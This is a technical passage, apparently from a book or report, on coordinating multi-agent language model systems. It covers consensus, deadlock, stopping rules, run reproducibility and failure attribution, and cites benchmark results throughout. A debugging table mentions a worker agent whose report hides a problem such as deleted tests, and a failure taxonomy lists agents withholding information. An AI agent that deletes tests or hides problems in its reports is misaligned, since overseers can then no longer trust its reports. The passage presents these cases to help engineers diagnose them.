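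The guarantee of serialisability holds only if agents judge their notifications correctly. In five of the hundred two-agent trials, an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't affect it. With eight agents, if each of the 28 pairs produced one notification and each notification had an independent 5% chance of being misjudged, the agents would get all 28 right only 24% of the time. Most pairs in the currency change wouldn't need to notify each other, so the real figure should be higher, but it would still fall as the company added agents that share files.

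### What databases and version control already solve

The faults in the currency change are largely old problems that database engineers already know how to solve. Git would catch the lost update if both agents changed the same lines, a task list with dependencies would prevent the early start, and checking whether anything an agent had read had since changed would catch the outdated reading. Cursor's hundreds of workers managed with ordinary version control once their tasks rarely overlapped.

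People also do well with these tools. Khatua and colleagues had pairs of human developers work under the same constraints as the agents. The pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three, so the difficulty of dividing the work can't be what held the agents back. The conference version of the study lists trouble with version control among the ways agents fail, so training may narrow the gap without any new kind of database.

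Yang and colleagues answer that the old methods assume short waits and quick retries. A database can repeat a failed operation thousands of times in the time an agent takes to think once. How much this matters depends on how often agents conflict, which the company can measure by counting rejected writes and failed merges while four agents work. If one write in twenty fails, retries add about 5% to the work and Git is enough. If half fail, the company should first try to divide the tasks differently, since every method of control adds less overhead when fewer agents need the same files.

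Contradictions in meaning are harder to prevent. Suppose the refunds agent converts each refund at the exchange rate on the refund date, and the reports agent uses the rate on the original invoice date. Both rules are reasonable. The agents edit different files, their tests pass and Git merges their work without a conflict, but the reports no longer match what customers received.

Serialisability doesn't rule out this contradiction. The agents would produce the same one by taking turns if the refunds agent finished first and the reports agent never opened the refunds code. A database can enforce a rule across several records, but somebody has to write the rule. The company could specify which date's exchange rate to use before the agents start, then test the merged code by refunding an old invoice after the rate has changed and comparing the payment with the report.

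## Getting agents to agree, and to stop

Suppose the company lets the agents working on refunds, reports, invoices and the payment page choose which date's exchange rate applies to refunds. Either date might work, but all four agents need to use the same one. Computer scientists call this problem consensus. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements for solving it, none of which requires the chosen value to be a good one. Every working participant must decide in finite time (termination), they must all decide on the same value (agreement), and one of them must have proposed that value (validity).

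### Three classical results

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), consider participants that follow fixed rules without random choices and exchange messages that can take arbitrarily long to arrive. They prove that if one participant may crash, every consensus protocol has at least one possible run that never ends, even if the choice is only between 0 and 1 and every message eventually arrives.

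Participants can't tell whether one of them has crashed or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, they may miss a vote that would have changed the outcome. The proof shows that the participants can start in a position where both decisions are still possible, and that some order of message deliveries keeps both possible forever. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of finishing, but such an order may be very unlikely, so most runs may still finish.

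The CAP theorem applies to systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves that such a system can't always be both consistent and available if the network may lose messages. Here, consistent means that the copies behave like a single one, so a read returns the latest completed write, and available means that every request that reaches a working machine gets a response. If the connection between two machines fails and one accepts a new exchange rate, a customer who then asks the other for the rate will get either the old rate, which makes the system inconsistent, or no answer, which makes it unavailable. The system can be both consistent and available while the connection works.

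Byzantine agreement allows for participants that do anything at all, including telling different participants different things. If messages carry no signatures, or if nobody knows how long they may take, n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. A short calculation shows why when delays are unknown. A participant can't wait for more than n − f votes, because the f faulty participants may never vote. But the f missing votes may come from honest participants that are merely slow, so f of the votes it has may be false. The honest votes it has, at least n − 2f, must outnumber the false ones:

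n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

Ten participants therefore tolerate three faulty ones. Each decides after seven votes, of which at least four are honest.

### What carries over to language model agents

Designers get around the first result by changing its assumptions. With a timeout, the system treats an agent as failed if it hasn't answered within, say, ten minutes. A protocol can also make random choices when votes are split, which can reduce the chance of never finishing to zero. However, a timeout sometimes excludes an agent that was only slow. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. A one-minute timeout would usually exclude the slowest model, which may have the best answer.

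The CAP theorem matters less if all the agents use one database on a reliable network. But an agent that works for ten minutes without reading its messages is like a machine that has lost its connection. The company can set a different rule for each kind of action, such as letting the agent continue with code that is easy to undo but making it check for messages before it pays a customer.

The Byzantine limit is easy to misuse because it covers how many agents can be faulty, not how likely faults are. If each of ten agents is faulty 10% of the time, independently of the others, more than three are faulty at once only 1.3% of the time. If all ten run the same model and misread the same instructions, all ten are faulty together 10% of the time. They would then agree quickly and unanimously on the wrong rule, and no protocol could help. The tests of rival agents showed that models from different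 companies also share mistakes, so a mixed team reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Language model agents also fail to agree when they could in theory. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none of them had a preference about which. Over hundreds of simulations, agreement was unreliable even without faulty agents, and it became less reliable as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts and stalls, and few came from a corrupted value.

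*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise reports failures well within the 3f + 1 limit. When every agent could talk to every other, adding classical filters restored agreement. These filters discard the most extreme values an agent receives before it updates its own. This suggests that ordinary code should handle the counting, while the models propose values and give reasons.

### When a majority doesn't last

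Classical protocols assume that a participant won't change its vote. But agents reconsider when they read each other's reasoning, so a majority may not last into the next round. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The first agent then notices its mistake and changes its answer to 13, so the majority answer becomes 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

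Their protocol, Aegean, therefore requires an answer to keep its support for several rounds:

1. The agents begin with an appointed leader or elect one by majority vote.
2. The leader sends everyone the task. Each agent solves it alone and returns its solution.
3. The leader waits for solutions from a majority, then sends that set to all the agents.
4. Each agent reads the set and returns a revised solution. The leader again waits for a majority.
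5. Code checks whether at least α solutions agree, and whether the same answer has had that support for β rounds in a row. If another answer takes the lead, the count of rounds starts again.
6. If both conditions hold, the leader returns the answer and the system cancels any agents still working. Otherwise, steps 3 to 5 repeat with the revised solutions.

If the leader crashes, the other agents elect a new one. The new leader asks a majority of agents for the latest set of solutions each has received. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so the new leader always learns of the set behind any answer already returned.

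Ruan and colleagues mostly used three agents, with α and β both set to 2 and a limit of five rounds. They compared Aegean with a system that waits for every agent in every round and then takes a majority vote. The times below are for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Problems | Aegean | Waiting for everyone | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.0 seconds | 49.2 seconds | 4.4 times |
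| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.8 seconds | 57.2 seconds | 3.3 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 26.4 seconds | 72.5 seconds | 1.3 times |
| IMO (olympiad mathematics) | 198.8 seconds | 543.6 seconds | 1.1 times |

Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the slower system's. On olympiad problems it was 47%, against 49.5% for the slower system and 18% for the best single model. In a separate test on school mathematics, Aegean was right 85% of the time when it accepted the first majority (β = 1). Requiring two rounds raised this to about 98%, and three or four rounds took longer without improving it.

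Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Aegean scored 60% on AIME with a mixed team, but five copies of the small model Qwen3-8B scored 95.8% in another test. The problems or settings probably differed. Ruan and colleagues didn't compare Aegean with a plain vote on the agents' first answers, which often does as well as discussion.

Aegean includes a proof that its answers never get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent's revised solution is at least as good as the best one it has read, but the paper's own test contradicts this. Llama 3.1 8B read solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was right on 70% of AIME problems. If the assumption held, Llama would have scored at least 70%, but it scored 54.4%. The only faulty agents Aegean can tolerate are those that stop responding, so it has no way to correct a leader that sends false information.

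### Choosing without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a design for systems in which some agents may be malicious. Several worker agents answer the question separately. A separate group of evaluators then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The evaluators share their scores, and each combines them with the same formula and picks the answer with the highest combined score. No agent leads, so an attacker can't stall the system by corrupting a leader.

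The formula is the geometric median. Each evaluator's five scores define a point in space, and the median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few extreme scores have little effect. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave an answer between 66 and 100 points, and a malicious one gave it zero. The combined score was 88.2, while the average would have been 78.9.

In a test with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer after Jo added six malicious ones. With a seventh, it chose the malicious worker's answer, although honest evaluators still outnumbered malicious ones eight to seven. Under the 3f + 1 rule, fifteen participants could tolerate only four faulty ones. DecentLLMs can tolerate more because it assumes signed messages and a known limit on delays.

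DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly. Jo estimated that a system in which a leader's answer needs two thirds of the votes would get 64 right, and one in which it needs a majority would get 50, but didn't run either system. For the majority system, for example, Jo assumed that the leader's answer would rank in the middle of all the workers' answers. DecentLLMs' evaluators were stronger models than its workers, so they might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

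A company that runs all its own agents has more reason to worry about stalls and shared mistakes than about deliberate deception, so a leader that the other agents can replace is probably enough. A leaderless design makes more sense when outsiders supply some of the agents.

### Agents that each see part of the evidence

In most of these tests every agent sees the same question, but in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) each agent sees only part of the evidence. The researchers, from Harvard University and the research laboratory of the Japanese company NTT, hide a flag chosen from 28 countries and show each agent a random piece covering a sixteenth of it. Some pieces identify the country and others fit several. In the main version, one agent at a time tells another which country it suspects and gives a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

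Pavlova and Tanaka say a group reaches consensus if at least 85% of its final guesses name the same country. They call a group polarised if it doesn't reach consensus and at least two countries each have 25% of the guesses. They ran groups of GPT-4o agents about forty times at each group size. The ranges below show how the results vary with the two thresholds.

| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Polarised |
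|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of sixteen. Groups of four agreed on the right country just as often, but when they failed, they were much more likely to agree on a wrong one. With so few runs, the best size could easily be somewhat above or below sixteen.

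Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the pattern to which pieces the agents get. Suppose 20% of pieces clearly show the right country, 3% seem to show a rival country, and agents with either kind never change their minds. The coverage formula for competing agents then gives the chance that at least one agent has a given kind of piece, with p replaced by that kind's share of all pieces.

| Agents | Someone has a clear piece | Someone has a misleading piece |
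|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 39% |
| 128 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Small groups of agents often lack decisive evidence, so they may drift to a wrong answer by copying one another. In a medium-sized group, at least one agent usually has the right evidence, and often none has misleading evidence. Large groups nearly always have both kinds, and the two sides keep persuading undecided agents in opposite directions.

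The explanation is plausible, but the model fits the results only loosely. Pavlova and Tanaka chose some of the model's values to match the results, and it still puts the best group size at 32. If undecided agents copy both sides equally readily, the model predicts no decline in accuracy as groups grow.

Larger groups were also harder to correct. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by 40 points in groups of eight but by only about 17 in groups of 128. They consider a split less dangerous than a false consensus, because some agents still hold the right answer. A split is also easier for an operator to notice. The game is far simpler than real work, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against using it to draw conclusions about systems in use.

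### Deadlock and work that goes round in circles

Two-phase locking often led to deadlock in the CoAgent tests. The standard example of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

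In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to five copies of a model at a time. They counted a run as deadlocked if every fork was taken and nobody held two, or if the philosophers hadn't finished their meals after thirty steps.

| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
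| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Random moves avoided deadlock at least as well as any model because all five philosophers rarely reached for the fork on the same side at once. When the philosophers took turns, Claude's failures were mostly standoffs in which philosophers held on to one fork and waited until the run timed out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried remedies on Gemini, the model that deadlocked most. With one round of messages before each move, the deadlock rate was still 87%, since all the agents announced their plans at once and none could respond. With three rounds, none of twenty runs deadlocked, but this took four to five times as many model calls. A prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left worked equally well without extra calls. With only twenty runs,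 the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%.

The company can use a similar rule for locked files, such as requiring agents to lock them in alphabetical order. A waiting agent then waits for a file later in the alphabet than any it holds. Each agent in a chain of waiting agents is therefore waiting for a later file than the agent before it, so the chain can't loop back to its start. The drawback is that agents have to know which files they need before locking any.

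Newer models still deadlock. A second study by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), used a slightly different version in which philosophers take turns in random order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored higher than Gemini because the scoring gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. A program that monitors agents should therefore count finished subtasks and check whether the agents are still active.

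Agents can also keep working without making progress. Suppose the tests for refunds require the exchange rate on the refund date, while the reviewer's instructions require the rate on the invoice date. The coder satisfies the reviewer and fails the tests, then satisfies the tests and is rejected by the reviewer. Every agent is following its instructions, so the loop could continue until the budget runs out. The program running the agents can detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each version and stopping when a version repeats. If the coder changes a comment each time, the fingerprints will differ, so the program should also stop when the same objections keep recurring.

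### Ways to stop, and their costs

A limit on rounds ends such loops, but no single limit suits every job. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, agents needed an average of 2.0 rounds for school mathematics problems and 4.1 for AIME problems. A limit of four would waste rounds on the school problems and cut off many of the AIME ones.

Suppose a coder and a reviewer work in a loop, and nine jobs in ten have a 50% chance of passing at each attempt. The tenth can never pass because its instructions conflict. With a limit of four attempts, 84% of jobs finish. A limit of eight raises this to 90% but uses 24% more attempts, and most of the extra attempts go to jobs that can't succeed. It would be better to send those jobs to a person sooner.

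A budget limits the cost directly, provided it covers the whole run. If an orchestrator can start ten workers and each worker can start ten more, a limit of one million tokens per agent allows 111 million in total. A run can also reach its budget or time limit while an agent is halfway through a change, so the system should merge only finished work and reserve some tokens or time to report what remains.

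Agents can also stop too early. Yang and colleagues cite the coordination test Silo-Bench, in which submitting an answer too soon accounted for 37.2% of failures and failing to agree for 29.9%. An agent often can't tell whether the others have finished. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), for example, 36 agents must agree on one colour, but each sees only its neighbours' choices. No agent can know that all 36 agree, so the game ends at consensus or after 50 rounds, rather than when an agent judges that it is over.

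The company can also give one agent authority to decide and to end the run. This settles disagreements quickly, but the result depends on that agent. In a version of the Flag Game where a manager read eight agents' reports without seeing the flag, GPT-5.4 as manager was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%. The manager can also stall, so code outside the agents must still enforce a time limit and be able to halt every agent, including the manager.

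The agents may still disagree when a limit ends the run. If five prefer the refund date and three the invoice date, the system shouldn't record the majority's choice as settled. It should give a person both rules, with an example refund worked out under each, and keep the affected code out of the release until that person decides.

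## Testing whether runs repeat, and finding the agent at fault

Suppose the agents settle on the refund date, finish the currency change and pass every test. Before the company gives them another change, it needs to know whether they would succeed again if they repeated this one. If a later run fails, it also needs to know which agent to correct.

Two runs of one system on the same task can differ in result (whether the code works), path and resource use (tokens, money and time). The path is the sequence of steps, including how many workers the orchestrator starts and what it tells them. These don't always change together. An orchestrator may divide the work differently in two runs and deliver good code both times, while a pipeline may go through the same four stages twice, use nearly the same resources, and get the refunds wrong in only one of the runs.

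### Where the differences come from

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely one. Runs should then repeat exactly, but servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which a server adds the same numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the total. For example, a computer that rounded to whole numbers would get 1,000,000 if it added 1,000,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, but 1,000,001 if it added the two small numbers first. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then bases every later token on different text.

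Routing means choosing, during a run, which agent acts next and what it works on. Timing matters when the outcome depends on which agent is faster.

| Source | Pipeline | Layered system | Agents working in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and hardware | Every stage | Every worker and the orchestrator | Every agent |
| Routing | How often gates send work back | The subtasks, the number of workers and their instructions | Which agent claims which task |
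| Timing | Timeouts | Which report arrives first, if the orchestrator doesn't wait for all of them | The order of reads and writes |

The outside world can also change between runs, for example when a website is down.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much runs vary at temperature zero. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. When they restarted a failed task from the beginning, the same failure came back 68% of the time, but it came back in all three attempts in only 41% of cases. An engineer who reruns a failed job to diagnose it will therefore often not see the original failure.

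Successes were even less repeatable. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Since about nine in ten of the original runs had failed, many of the 54 successes were probably lucky.

### How many orders parallel agents allow

Suppose two agents take ten steps each. Each agent's own steps stay in order, so an interleaving is a choice of which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first agent:

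20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A pipeline allows only one order of steps, but three agents working at the same time, with ten steps each, allow 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), or about 5.6 trillion. At one test per second, trying every order would take about two days for two agents and 176,000 years for three.

Most of these orders give the same result, because swapping two neighbouring steps changes nothing if they involve different files. Suppose each of the two agents reads the payment processor file once and later saves an edited copy. Those four steps have six possible orders. In two of them, one agent saves before the other reads, and both changes survive. In the other four, both agents read the file before either saves, which causes a lost update.

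An engineer can write a program that delays steps to force each of the six orders, which is far more practical than testing all 184,756. Ordinary test runs are a poor substitute because the six orders aren't equally likely, and a harmful one may not occur until the system is in use.

### Measuring success over several runs

The coverage formula for rival agents also gives the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, which researchers often call pass@k. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k, as for the stages of a pipeline. When p is 0.9, ten runs are practically certain to include at least one success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. Pass@k suits a company that can run several attempts and recognise a good one, while the chance that all k succeed is more useful to a company that runs the system once per job and relies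 on the result.

To estimate the second measure, the company can run one job n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If eight of ten runs succeed and k is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs and 56 ways to pick three successful ones, so the estimate is 47%. The shortcut of cubing 0.8 gives 51%, but it tends to overestimate when there are few runs.

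The company should calculate the chance that every run succeeds for each job, then average the results. When Luan and colleagues ran 54 tasks three times each, 47.5% of runs succeeded. Cubing that overall rate gives 11%, but 15 of the tasks (28%) succeeded all three times, because some tasks were much more reliable than others.

Ten successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a system that fails a quarter of the time will pass all ten runs about 6% of the time.

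### Whether larger teams vary more

The comparison of five architectures by Kim and colleagues includes the spread in the number of turns.

| Architecture | Average turns | Spread | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | ±2.1 | 29% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | ±3.2 | 28% |
| Debating agents | 26.1 | ±7.5 | 29% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 27.7 | ±8.1 | 29% |
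| Hybrid | 44.3 | ±12.4 | 28% |

The number of turns varies about six times as much for the hybrid team as for the single agent, but the hybrid team also takes about six times as many turns. The table doesn't define its measure of spread. If it is a standard deviation, a company that allowed for two standard deviations above the average would budget 11.4 turns for the single agent and 69.1 for the hybrid team, both a little under 1.6 times the average. The hybrid team needs a bigger reserve, but its number of turns is no less predictable relative to its average.

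If the agents' turn counts varied independently, the highs and lows would partly cancel out, and three agents that each varied by 28% would have a combined spread of only 16%. The combined spread of the three independent agents didn't shrink this way, so something they shared, probably the difficulty of the task, seems to have lengthened or shortened all their work together. The spread may therefore come mostly from differences between tasks, and the company can't use it to estimate how much the cost of one task would vary on a second run or how often the result would change.

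### Fourteen kinds of failure

Repeated runs show how often a system fails, but an engineer has to read the traces to find out why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and produced a classification of failures called MAST. Experts first read 150 traces, naming each problem as they found it and merging names that meant the same thing. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model used the finished definitions to label a larger set, for a total of 1,642 traces.

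The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is how often two annotators agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If each marks a failure in 10% of traces, they would agree by chance on 82% of traces, mostly that the failure is absent. If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. The human annotators reached 0.88 after revising the definitions, and o1 reached 0.77 against the human labels.

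| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
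| | Not asking for missing information | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking only part of the work, or none | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contain several. They also don't measure how much damage each failure does. Repeating a finished step may only waste tokens, while wrongly approving the refunds code lets an error into the product.

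Each category's share of failures depends on which systems and tasks the researchers chose. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for only 1.9% of the failures in MAST, but a similar fault was the most common in the failed pairs of coding agents that Khatua and colleagues examined. An earlier version of MAST, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Their order has stayed the same, but a difference of a few points between two categories probably means little.

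*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the systems in MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that three of the failures (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise in the same form between agents that keep information private from each other. Those three make up a fifth of the labels in MAST, so a company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents should expect a different mix of failures.

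Cemri and colleagues also report failure rates from 41% to 86.7% for existing frameworks. Well-known multi-agent systems of the time, running models such as GPT-4o, therefore failed often enough to need this kind of analysis. But each framework had its own benchmark, so the one with the lowest rate may have had the easiest tasks. The rates also don't show that working in teams caused the failures, since a single agent might have failed on the same tasks.

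Even people find such categories hard to apply. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which develops a later classification, annotators' initial agreement had a kappa of only 0.3–0.4, largely because many cases lay on the border between two categories.

### Naming the agent and the step

MAST describes what went wrong in a trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can also name the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 systems. A program generated 126 of the systems for particular questions, and people designed the other one, Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them.

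GPT-4o read the records in three ways. In one, it read each record all at once and named the right agent 53.5% of the time. In another, it read one step at a time, stopped at the first apparent mistake, and named the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 didn't do consistently better. Step accuracy is the harder test because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent acted several times.

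Even these weak methods were useful when their verdicts were combined across many failures. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. A company with fifty failed runs might learn that its refunds worker needs better instructions, even if half of the individual verdicts are wrong.

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Their group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes each agent's full input and the system's design and settings.

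| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, design and settings | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything in the trace | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The model also knew the correct answer to each task. Without it, the best scores were 61% and 28%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, EMFA, has the highest step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compares, including CHIEF, which it lists as the previous best. EMFA models how an error passes from one step to the next. Every method was still much worse at naming the step at fault than the agent. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on about 2,500 failures with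 labelled steps.

An automatic method that finds the faulty step a third of the time can help an engineer decide where to look first, but it isn't reliable enough to rewrite an agent's instructions without anyone checking.

### When several agents could have prevented the failure

Finding the agent at fault is difficult partly because more than one agent can be at fault. The refunds specification, for example, wrongly required two decimal places in every currency. If the reviewer had been told to check the specification against the original request but approved the work anyway, either the agent that wrote the specification or the reviewer could have prevented the error in dinar refunds by doing its job.

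Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Both errors here are decisive, and in such cases they blame the agent that made the earlier one, which is the specification agent. Chen and colleagues place the fault at the point where the system lost its chance to recover. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake, they hold that agent responsible, which here is the reviewer. The correct answer for the same trace therefore differs between the two benchmarks, which is another reason not to compare their scores directly.

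Blame is also hard to assign when a run has two unrelated faults. Suppose the money module rounds dinars wrongly and the email agent separately uses the wrong currency symbol. Correcting only one of these faults would still leave a faulty product. The definition from Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that every step after the correction also goes right. It therefore puts all the blame on the money module, which came first, even though fixing that module alone wouldn't have made the run succeed.

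*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have no single right attribution. Models identified plausible causes well when the paper sampled them repeatedly and accepted several points of view. Accepting more answers makes any test easier, but it is realistic when an engineer could repair the refunds pipeline in more than one place.

The engineer usually needs to know which repair would prevent the most failures for the least effort. In the decimal places example, the company could run the job ten times with a corrected specification and ten times with stricter instructions for the reviewer. If the first repair works ten times and the second seven, the specification is the better place to start. The stricter instructions may still be useful, since they could help the reviewer catch mistakes in other specifications. If the evidence doesn't favour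 any cause, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the failure as unresolved.

### Replaying a failed run

Comparing repairs is difficult if everything before the repair also changes from run to run. Luan and colleagues built a tool called SymTrace to keep the earlier steps fixed:

1. During the original run, it saves every request to a model or tool, the reply, and its place in the order.
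2. For a replay, it restarts the system with the same task and settings.
3. When an agent makes a request, SymTrace checks that it matches the saved one and returns the saved reply. If they differ, the replay stops.
4. At the suspected step, the engineer makes a change, and the system runs live from there.

Without any repair, this raised the share of runs that reproduced the original failure from 68% to 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could replay only two or three steps, and 26 points when it could replay nine or more. The live part still varied. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it during the replay.

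Luan and colleagues then tried to repair the 536 failures. Restarting the whole task up to three times succeeded in 6.9% of cases. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer, or adding a critic, did no better. A single replay with a correction at a suspicious step succeeded in 20.2%, against 3.7% for a replay from a random step. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of a specific correction, and it used only one model.

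A rerun can succeed without fixing what went wrong the first time. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun, they still didn't have the records, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and this happened to match the accepted answer.

A company that replays its own runs also has to restore the files and database, because replaying a saved reply doesn't repeat the change it describes. Once the live part of the replay begins, the agents need a test version of the payment processor, or they may issue real refunds.

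### Where to look in each arrangement

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises ruling out the test and the environment before blaming an agent. For example, a test that still expects two decimal places will reject correct code for dinars. The engineer can check for this by running known-correct code through the same test.

In a pipeline, an engineer can find the faulty stage faster by binary search than by checking every output in reverse order. If a wrong total stays wrong once it appears, the engineer can check the middle stage, keep halving the remaining range, and find the source among twenty stages in at most five checks. This can mislead if a later stage repairs an error and another introduces a new one, as happened in Barrak's pipelines. The engineer also has to check what each output is based on. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident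 probability because no later stage had checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

After finding the first faulty output, the engineer replays that stage ten times from its recorded input. If the stage fails every time, the cause is probably the input, the instructions or the model. If it fails only once, a gate with a retry may be enough.

In a layered system, the engineer compares what each agent was supposed to do with what it did and what it reported:

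| Comparison | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| The request and the list of subtasks | The orchestrator left something out, such as gift vouchers |
| The subtask and the worker's instructions | The orchestrator explained it badly |
| The instructions and the changed files | The worker did something else |
| The changed files and the worker's report | The report hid a problem, such as deleted tests |
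| The reports and the finished product | The orchestrator combined the work wrongly |

The first mismatch is the best place to start, because it may have caused the later ones. These comparisons require a trace that includes the instructions each worker received.

For parallel agents, the trace must also show which version of each file an agent read or wrote. Clocks on different machines can show different times, so the shared folder should number every read and write in one sequence. SymTrace records the order of events but doesn't control it during a replay, so the replay stops if the agents' requests arrive in another order. The company needs a program that holds each step until its turn in the recorded order.

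The engineer can then change the order and see whether the fault disappears. In the lost update described earlier, the payment page agent read the payment processor file before the refunds agent saved its change. If the program makes the payment page agent wait to read the file until after that save, both changes should survive. Each agent edited its own copy correctly, so rewriting either one's instructions is unlikely to help. The engineer should make the shared folder reject any save based on an old version, then force the four harmful orders again to confirm that the folder rejects such saves.

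## Supervising a system as the number of agents grows

The currency change needs at most eight agents at once, and an engineer could follow much of what they do. Suppose the company later runs a hundred agents across its whole product, each taking 60 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends a minute and a half on each action reads 40 an hour, or 0.7% of the total.

| Agents | Actions per hour | Share one reviewer can read | Reviewers needed to read everything |
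|---|---|---|---|
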